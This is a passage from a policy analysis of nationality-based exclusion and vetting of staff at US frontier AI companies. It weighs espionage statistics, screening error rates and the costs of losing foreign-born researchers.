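The clearance rule excludes four people because they are foreign, before any investigation begins. Only the two Americans' cases could show whether the investigation itself would have caught anyone, and what it would have found about either is a guess. None of the rules would obviously help with an approach to a company's leader, such as the one Chinese intelligence allegedly made to Nvidia's chief executive. Lau and colleagues describe his affair, but nobody has proved it was an espionage operation.

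The table also makes strict rules look better than they are, because it includes only people who were caught or accused. For example, a rule that excluded every engineer in California would have stopped most of them. Judging a rule also requires an estimate of how many honest people it would exclude, which the court cases can't provide.

### Counts of past spies

The *Survey of Chinese Espionage in the United States Since 2000*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, listed 224 publicly reported cases by 2023. Where those responsible were identified, about half were Chinese soldiers or officials, about two-fifths were private Chinese citizens, and about a tenth were other people, usually Americans whom Chinese officials had recruited.

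The CSIS list can't show what share of Chinese employees spy, because it doesn't count those who did nothing wrong. Campaigners sometimes cite lists like this as evidence about Chinese employees, but CSIS set out to list China's spying, so it is not surprising that most of the culprits were Chinese. Nearly half of the cases were hacking, often by people in China who never had an American employer. The list also leaves out more than 1,200 intellectual property lawsuits by American companies against Chinese ones, so it undercounts commercial theft.

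In *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (2021), Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours more immigration, counted 1,485 people whom the authorities identified as spying or committing related crimes in the United States from 1990 to 2019. Of these, 890 were foreign-born, 583 were native-born and the rest were of unknown origin. In an average year, about one foreign-born resident in 2.2 million was an identified spy, compared with one native-born American in 13.1 million.

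Foreign-born residents were therefore about six times as likely to be identified as spies, though the absolute risk was tiny for both groups. This supports advocates of a bar more than Nowrasteh's politics might suggest. But his definition of a spy was broad, and Mexico was among the most common countries of birth, which probably reflects smuggling more than espionage. "Foreign-born" also includes naturalised citizens, whom most of the proposed bars would exempt. He compared whole populations, not engineers with access to trade secrets, whose rates might be higher or closer together.

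All such counts depend on whom investigators look at. If the FBI watches Chinese scientists more closely than others, it will catch a larger share of the guilty ones and accuse more of the innocent ones. Andrew Chongseh Kim, a law professor, looked for signs of this in *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* (2018), drawing on a random sample of 136 cases under the Economic Espionage Act, the law used against Ding. The cases covered 187 defendants charged between 1997 and 2015.

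People of Chinese heritage made up 17 per cent of the defendants until 2009 and 52 per cent afterwards. About one in five defendants of Asian heritage was never proven guilty of espionage or another serious crime, roughly twice the rate for other defendants. Convicted defendants of Asian heritage received sentences about twice as long as those of other convicted defendants. Kim later extended the study to 276 defendants, including some from the years of the China Initiative, and again found large disparities.

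He had to infer people's heritage from their names, which is a rough method. A dropped case does not prove innocence, since prosecutors may drop one to protect secret sources. The rise after 2009 could also reflect more theft on China's behalf, closer attention from prosecutors, or both. Still, a twofold difference in failed prosecutions is hard to explain if prosecutors required equally strong evidence against everyone. This bias probably explains part of Nowrasteh's sixfold difference, though how much is unclear.

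### Americans who passed the checks

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (2017), by Katherine Herbig of the Defense Department's personnel security centre, covers 209 Americans who spied or tried to between 1947 and 2015. Most had held a security clearance, and many had volunteered to spy for a foreign government rather than being recruited.

Her data include only Americans, so they cannot show whether foreigners spy more often, but they do show how investigators can miss spies who meet the citizenship test. Aldrich Ames was born in Wisconsin and joined the CIA in 1962. He began selling secrets to Moscow in 1985, partly because he was in debt. An investigation in 1962 could not have found this crime because he had not yet considered it.

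Later checks should have caught Aldrich Ames. He bought a house for $540,000 in cash on a salary of about $70,000, and he passed lie-detector tests in 1986 and 1991 while spying. The FBI did not arrest him until 1994.

Ana Montes's case weakens the argument for clearances more. She had already agreed to help Cuba when the Defense Intelligence Agency hired her in 1985, so there was something for investigators to find, but they cleared her and she spied for 16 years.

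Supporters can answer that about four million Americans hold clearances and only a few turn out to be spies in an average year. That may mean that vetting keeps dangerous people out, or that very few people would spy in any case. Nobody can tell which from these data, because the people the government rejects don't get secrets they could pass on.

In an earlier study, Herbig found that about a third of the Americans who had started spying since 1990 were naturalised citizens, and more than half had relatives or other close ties abroad. Both shares are much larger than before 1990, which supports the clearance system's attention to foreign influence. But they don't show how many naturalised Americans with relatives abroad hold clearances and keep secrets.

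### A company with three insiders

The number of honest staff matters, as this invented example shows. Suppose a company has 3,000 staff, including 300 Chinese nationals, and three of the staff are insiders, two of them Chinese nationals.

In this company, two of the 300 Chinese nationals are insiders, compared with one of the 2,700 other staff. Chinese nationals are therefore 18 times as likely to be insiders, three times the ratio that Nowrasteh found between foreign-born and native-born residents. If the company bars all 300, it removes two insiders along with 298 innocent people, who make up more than 99 per cent of the group, and the third insider keeps working there.

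Suppose the company has a vetting process that catches 80 per cent of insiders and wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest staff. Both figures are invented too, and 80 per cent is probably too high for trained spies. The company could vet everyone or only the Chinese nationals.

| Policy | Honest people barred or flagged | Insiders found, on average | Insiders left, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar all Chinese nationals | 298 | 2 | 1 |
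| Vet all 3,000 staff | About 300 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Vet only the Chinese nationals | About 30 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

Vetting everyone flags about as many honest people as the nationality bar excludes, and finds slightly more insiders. Its main advantage is that the company can review the people it flags, whereas the bar gives those it excludes no chance to clear themselves. But more than 99 per cent of those flagged are innocent, so a manager who treats a flag as proof will nearly always be wrong.

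A second check of the same quality would reduce the number of honest people flagged from 300 to about 30 and still find about 1.9 insiders, if the two checks make different mistakes. They often won't, because a second investigator using the same database will probably repeat the first one's error.

Vetting only the Chinese nationals looks most efficient, because it flags about 19 honest people for each insider it finds, compared with 125 when the company vets everyone. This is the best statistical argument for using nationality at all, and it supports closer scrutiny, not exclusion. But the argument depends entirely on the invented 18-to-1 difference. Singling out staff this way would also be risky under US discrimination law and would leave the third insider unexamined.

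### Lie detectors

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published a similar calculation in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). A polygraph records signs of stress, such as changes in breathing and blood pressure, while someone answers questions. The council's committee imagined a government agency testing 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. An examiner can choose how suspicious a result must be before the employee fails, so the committee calculated the results for a strict pass mark and a lenient one.

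| How the examiner sets the test | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Honest people who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| To spare most honest people | 2 | 8 | 39 |

With the strict setting, about 200 honest people fail for every spy who does. With the lenient one, the number drops to about 20, but eight of the ten spies pass. The committee assumed a more accurate test than it expected agencies to achieve in practice, and concluded that polygraphs were too inaccurate to rely on for screening employees.

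At the strict setting, the polygraph wrongly fails 16 per cent of honest people, or about 480 in the company with 3,000 staff. The hypothetical vetting process, with its 10 per cent error rate, is therefore a better test than the polygraph under the committee's optimistic assumptions.

Agencies that use polygraphs reply that the tests deter some spies from applying and prompt others to confess. The committee accepted that both could happen, but thought the effects depended partly on people believing that polygraphs work. Private AI companies mostly can't use polygraphs, so these results are relevant to a clearance requirement but not to vetting by employers.

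Interviews, financial checks and reviews of foreign contacts may work better than a polygraph, but nobody has published comparable error rates for them. Measuring those rates would be hard because a researcher would need a large group of people whose loyalty was already known.

### Whether a rare disaster justifies exclusion

These numbers do not settle the argument about a bar. Supporters can argue that barring 298 honest people is justified if a single theft could give a rival state the most powerful AI in the world. Courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt because wrongly imprisoning someone is terrible, but losing access to a set of files is much less serious.

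The argument for barring Chinese nationals is stronger than it looks when insiders are rare. If such companies have three insiders each on average, the chance that a company has at least one is about 95 per cent. The bar cuts the average to one and the chance to about 63 per cent, which is still poor protection. If insiders are a hundred times rarer, the bar cuts the chance from about 3 per cent to about 1 per cent, removing two-thirds of the risk.

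When insiders are rarer, a ban also excludes more honest people for each insider it stops. At that rate, companies would have to bar about 15,000 Chinese nationals to stop one insider. Someone who thinks a stolen model could decide a war might accept that. But they would also find the remaining 1 per cent chance of catastrophe intolerable, and the same reasoning would justify strict controls on Americans.

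Opponents can say that the company should put the effort into limiting what all 3,000 people can take, because those limits would also constrain the third insider. The Twitter case supports this argument. Abouammo allegedly read users' private information that his job did not authorise him to see. If Twitter's systems had blocked him, his nationality and motives would not have mattered.

This seems the better place to spend money first when protecting model weights. Hiring decisions matter more for protecting methods, because people can remember them. But careful screening when hiring would probably not have stopped Ding, since no one has shown that he had done anything wrong by the time Google hired him in 2019.

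## How far AI companies depend on foreign-born staff, and what restrictions cost

The case for barring hundreds of honest people to stop one insider depends partly on how hard those people would be to replace and where they would go next. American AI companies clearly rely on researchers born abroad, but outsiders can't say how heavily. Most published figures describe university researchers, conference paper authors or students, though people often quote these figures as if they described the staff of OpenAI or Anthropic.

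### What the figures count

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) based its 70 per cent figure on a ranking of people who published AI papers from American institutions between 2010 and 2021. CSET's *Voices of Innovation* combines the top 100 by number of papers, by citations, and by h-index, a measure of how many well-cited papers a person has. The lists overlap, so they contain 217 people in all. At least 152 were born or educated abroad, including 50 from China and 14 from India.

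About 74 per cent of the 217 people worked mainly at universities. Most were over 45, and CSET thinks most of the immigrants probably arrived before 2010. Many have therefore had time to become citizens, so a nationality bar might affect few of them. The ranking also stops in 2021, the year Anthropic was founded.

VOA reported in 2023 that 70 per cent of graduate students in AI-related subjects at American universities came from abroad. Lawfare gives roughly the same figure for college-educated technology workers in Silicon Valley, most of whom do not build AI models.

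The best-known source on Chinese researchers is MacroPolo, a former think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago. Its staff took a random sample of papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and looked up where each author had studied and worked. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) found that 47 per cent of authors in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent in 2019. The 2022 sample had 867 authors, which gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points, according to MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*.

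Those percentages cover authors worldwide. Among authors at American institutions, the share who took their first degree in China rose from 27 per cent in 2019 to 38 per cent in 2022, according to Asia Business Daily's *US AI's 'Hidden Ally' China*. Yusuf Mahmood claims that 38 per cent of top researchers at American *companies* took their first degree in China. His figure probably comes from the same MacroPolo data, which counts universities and companies together.

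Some later figures are unreliable. MacroPolo closed, and its staff said they would publish nothing new on its archived website, but a "Version 3.0" of *The Global AI Talent Tracker* has since appeared there. It puts the share of China's graduates working in China at 11 per cent, down from 16 per cent in 2019, whereas the original data put the 2019 share at 37 per cent. Just Security gives figures that match Version 3.0, including a claim that 72 per cent of Chinese-educated AI researchers now work at American institutions. The share in the original 2019 sample was 56 per cent.

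Evidence about individual companies is thin. When Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a new "superintelligence" laboratory in June 2025, he named 11 researchers who were joining it. All were immigrants and seven were born in China, according to Metz and Tan's New York Times article, *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*. But these were star recruits, and Meta employs far more AI researchers.

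Visa applications also suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted more foreign staff. In the second quarter of the 2026 fiscal year, the US government certified 59 applications from Anthropic for H-1B visas, which let companies hire skilled foreigners, up from 10 a year earlier. OpenAI's total rose from 20 to 63, according to Business Today (2026). Google, Amazon and Microsoft were filing fewer applications at the time. The totals don't show how many foreigners work at Anthropic or OpenAI, because a certified application is an early step towards a visa and may be for someone the company already employs.

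### Chinese citizens, Chinese graduates and Chinese Americans

MacroPolo's percentages describe where people went to university, so they can't be used to estimate how many staff a nationality bar would remove. An American citizen who took a first degree in Shanghai counts as Chinese, and a Chinese citizen who took one in America counts as American. Brookings gives the example of Ricky Wang, a member of the team behind OpenAI's video generator Sora, who grew up in China and went to university at Berkeley. A Californian whose parents emigrated from China also counts as American, although she too might face pressure through her family.

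A hypothetical company with 500 people in sensitive roles and the same mix of degrees as MacroPolo's 2022 sample of authors at American institutions would have about 190 people with a first degree from China. If a third of them had become American and half of the rest had green cards, about 127 would still be Chinese citizens, of whom about 63 would be on visas. A bar on all Chinese citizens would therefore remove twice as many people as one that exempted green-card holders, as the GATE Act does. The shares who are American or have green cards are guesses, because the companies have not published their answers to Senators Grassley and Banks.

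Waiting times for green cards affect these proportions. CSET found that, in 2022, Chinese professionals applying through one of the main routes for people with advanced degrees waited about four years, and Indians at least 11. Long waits keep people on visas, so if the United States issued green cards faster, it would lose fewer researchers to an export order or bar that exempted permanent residents.

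Press coverage of the June 2026 order often confused ancestry with citizenship. The Financial Express article *Claude Fable's Indian origin CTO and CPO legally locked out* listed Anthropic executives, including the chief financial officer, who might lose access because of their Indian origin, without establishing whether they were American citizens.

### Who has stayed

Most top Chinese AI researchers in the United States have stayed there. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, followed up the 100 people in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had a first degree from China and were working or studying at American institutions. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were finishing their training.

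The sample was only 100 people, so the true share could easily be anywhere from about 79 to 92 per cent. The figure is close to the long-run rate of about 90 per cent for Chinese researchers who took doctorates in America, and it covers a period that included the China Initiative, threats to ban Chinese students, and the pandemic. The share was similar in CSET's older group, where nearly 87 per cent of foreign-born or foreign-educated researchers still had an American post in 2022, though some also had a job abroad.

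Averages can obscure the importance of individual departures. One of the ten who went to China was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. The company has raised more than $1 billion, and many American start-ups build products on its Kimi models. Two others took leading AI roles at large Chinese technology companies.

The Carnegie study can't show how many people never came to America. Chinese institutions employed 11 per cent of the researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample and 28 per cent in 2022, and more of China's and India's graduates were staying at home. In 2022, 42 per cent of leading researchers were working outside their home country, down 13 percentage points from 2019. Better jobs at home probably explain part of this shift, and American policy may explain some of it.

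### The China Initiative

The best evidence of how suspicion affects researchers comes from universities. The Justice Department's China Initiative, which began in November 2018, targeted economic espionage, but prosecutors also charged academics, often for hiding Chinese funding or jobs on grant applications rather than for theft. In 2021, MIT Technology Review counted 148 defendants. Nearly 90 per cent were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted by then, though some cases were still open and some defendants were in China.

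Several of the best-known academic cases collapsed. In January 2022, for example, prosecutors dropped charges against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The department ended the programme the next month. The official in charge said that he had found no racial bias in the prosecutions, but that grouping them under one name had created a harmful impression of bias.

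In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie, Xihong Lin and colleagues analysed a survey from the winter of 2021–22 of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. About 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country, and 45 per cent of those who had won federal grants now avoided applying for them. But 89 per cent still wanted to contribute to American leadership in science. The Asian American Scholar Forum, which campaigned against the China Initiative, ran the survey, and scientists who were worried may have been more likely to answer.

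The same study tracked departures through the addresses on scientific papers. About 900 scientists of Chinese descent who had begun their careers in America left in 2010 and about 2,600 left in 2021, by which time about two-thirds were going to China. According to a later summary from Stanford University, departures rose by 75 per cent after the China Initiative began. Departures were already rising, however, and the pandemic and better-funded Chinese universities probably contributed, so the initiative did not cause all of the increase.

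Studies with comparison groups have found smaller effects. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) used CVs and publication records to compare ethnically Chinese students and scientists with others as relations between America and China worsened. Between 2016 and 2019, Chinese students became 16 per cent less likely to choose an American doctoral programme, and those who did were 4 per cent less likely to stay afterwards. They tended to go to other English-speaking countries instead. Anti-Chinese feeling also appeared to reduce the output of ethnically Chinese scientists in America by 2 to 6 per cent.

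Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science*, studied a related campaign by the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research. In 2018 the agency began pressing universities about grant-holders' undisclosed foreign ties. Using data on more than 100,000 scientists, the study compared those who had collaborated with scientists in China with those who had collaborated with scientists in other foreign countries. The first group became less productive after the investigations began, especially when the measure accounted for citations. The fall was greater in fields that relied more on the agency's funding.

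Supporters of restrictions could find some encouragement in *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (Philippe Aghion, Céline Antonin and colleagues, 2023), which compares scientists in China who had worked with Americans with those who had worked with Europeans. After 2018 the quality of papers by those who had worked with Americans fell relative to the other group's, and the most productive scientists suffered most. Suspicion therefore seems to have slowed research in both China and the United States. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy, argues that restrictions weaken American talent more than they harm China. However, none of these studies measures both losses on the same scale.

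### Whether company staff would react the same way

These results carry over only partly to AI companies. Academics feared losing federal grants or going to prison over a disclosure form, but engineers at companies rarely apply for grants. Many academics also need to work openly with colleagues abroad, which a frontier company would seldom allow. An engineer who leaves OpenAI may give up millions of dollars in shares, while a professor who moves to Beijing may get a raise and a bigger laboratory.

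Staff can also leave a company without leaving the country. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher, stayed in America when he left Anthropic for its rival Google in 2025. He left partly because Anthropic's executives had publicly called China a serious security threat. "I strongly disagree with the anti-China statements", he wrote in a blog post quoted by Metz and Tan. A different researcher with the same name left OpenAI and became chief AI scientist at the Chinese technology company Tencent that year.

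Barring everyone of one nationality from sensitive work would go further than the China Initiative, which frightened many scientists but left most of them in their jobs. None of the studies covers such a rule. The Carnegie figure is therefore good evidence that leading researchers will put up with hostility and visa trouble while they still have interesting work, but much weaker evidence of what they would do if they lost that work.

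The June 2026 order tested this dependence only briefly, because Commerce Secretary Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the restrictions on one model within two weeks. OpenAI's Jason Kwon told colleagues that the company had argued forcefully to the government that it needed to hire the best people from anywhere in the world, according to reporting by The Information cited in The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026). *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) argues that a similar rule for every company might make developing frontier models illegal in practice, because so many foreigners work on them.

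Fortune (2026) reports that Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American companies to return to China. By early December there was no public sign that this had happened on any scale. That is only weak evidence against his prediction, because the order lasted just 18 days and people often take months to change jobs.

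### Recruiters abroad, and China's own limits

Chinese employers have become much more attractive. Sheehan and Zhuang point out that five or ten years ago, few jobs in China were at the forefront of AI research. Now a graduate can train leading models there without moving abroad or working in a second language. The Chinese government also recruits through state programmes such as Qiming, which, according to Just Security, has approached leading foreign researchers with no ties to China.

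The Gulf states are smaller competitors for researchers but have plenty of money. Abu Dhabi founded the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and hired Eric Xing, a Chinese-born professor at Carnegie Mellon, as its president. In 2025 the university opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley, so a researcher excluded by a frontier company could join a Gulf institution without leaving California, unless the rules covered that laboratory too.

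China also restricts travel by its AI staff. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The officials feared that travellers might reveal secrets, or that the American government might detain executives and use them as bargaining chips. The Information reported that the company behind DeepSeek, a leading Chinese model, had taken some employees' passports.

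These limits suggest that the Chinese government is as worried as the American government about researchers taking what they know abroad. They also make returning to China riskier, because someone who joins a sensitive project there may not be able to leave again. That probably helps American companies keep Chinese staff, though it will help less if America restricts them too. Chinese researchers in the United States already say they are wary of travelling in case officials do not let them back in.

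### Managing with fewer foreign staff

Supporters of restrictions can accept all of this and still argue that the loss is tolerable, because high pay will keep most foreign staff in America even if a rule moves them to less interesting work. That is plausible for engineers in general, but less so for the leading researchers companies would most hate to lose, because rivals elsewhere can also pay them well and would let them do the more interesting work.

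Supporters also argue that Americans could fill the posts. America has strong researchers. In MacroPolo's 2022 sample, about 37 per cent of the authors at American institutions had taken their first degree in the United States, up from 31 per cent in 2019. A single company could probably replace its foreign staff by offering more money, but if every frontier company had to do so at once, they would be competing for the same Americans.

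The domestic supply of staff would take years to grow. The National Foundation for American Policy's *AI and H-1B Visas* (2026) reports that only a small percentage of full-time graduate students in key technology subjects at American universities are citizens or permanent residents. The foundation favours more immigration, but the broad pattern is not in dispute. A doctorate usually takes at least five years, so a student who starts in 2027 would be ready around 2032. That may be too late if the decisive advances come much sooner, as Leopold Aschenbrenner and others expect.

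Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code, so an AI company might eventually do the same work with far fewer engineers. A nationality bar would then deprive it of less labour. But each remaining employee would control more of the work, so a single traitor could do more damage.

The most serious argument for restrictions is that a smaller, more trusted team is worth some lost progress. In the earlier example, cutting the number of people with access from 500 to 250 lowered the chance of at least one traitor by about 17 percentage points. If a theft would wipe out a 12-month lead over China, the cut saves about two months of lead on average (17 per cent of 12).

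If the smaller team works 10 per cent more slowly for two years, the company loses about 2.4 months, so it roughly breaks even. A 24-month lead would make the cut worthwhile, and a 20 per cent slowdown would make it a mistake. Since losing half of a research team could easily slow it by more than 20 per cent, the case for a small team is strongest when the people who lose access contribute little. A company can identify those people by their jobs, but if it chooses by nationality, it will lose some of its best researchers.

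The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants more skilled immigration, has asked the government to help operators of the most advanced data centres screen personnel, and to make it easier for foreign AI researchers to get visas and green cards. It cites thefts by foreign nationals as a reason for better security, but does not propose excluding them.

### What an excluded researcher takes with her

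Someone excluded from a company keeps her knowledge of its methods. Trade-secret law forbids her to pass on the company's secrets, and export rules may also apply, but both are hard to enforce against someone living abroad. She may lawfully use her general skills anywhere, and California refuses to enforce almost all agreements that stop employees from joining competitors.

If a rule applied to only one company, the researchers it pushed out would mostly go to American rivals, as Yao did. If it applied to every frontier company, they would have to choose between less advanced work in America and a job abroad. A nationwide rule would therefore be more likely than a single company's policy to send people to China.

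If the companies dismissed 100 Chinese researchers, there would be about a 10 per cent chance, at the earlier odds, that at least one of them was a traitor. In the Carnegie sample, 10 of 100 moved to Chinese institutions over six years with no bar on their employment. If dismissal doubled that number, ten more experienced researchers would move to China, and the companies would have avoided a small chance of one theft.

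Supporters can answer that these losses differ in kind. A researcher who leaves takes only the methods she already knows, while a spy who stays can keep sending new ones. Someone with the right access could also steal the weights, which would give China a finished model at once. Excluding someone therefore makes more sense if she can copy the weights by herself than if her value lies mostly in what she remembers. But a company can remove her ability to copy the weights without dismissing her.

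The American government has made this choice before. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his security clearance in 1950 when officials accused him of being a communist, which they never proved. They kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge of secret work would go out of date, and then let him go to China in exchange for American prisoners. He became a leader of the Chinese missile programme, though China might have built missiles without him. He could still train engineers and run a large project after the five-year delay, and those abilities probably mattered more to China than his old secrets.

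The risk is greatest with staff who already know the most, so a government that wanted a bar could apply it only to new recruits. Existing staff would keep their jobs and have less reason to leave, but the company would still be exposed to any insider it had already hired. Applicants turned away would have no company secrets to take elsewhere. The harm would come later and be harder to see, as strong students chose to build their careers in Beijing, London or Toronto.
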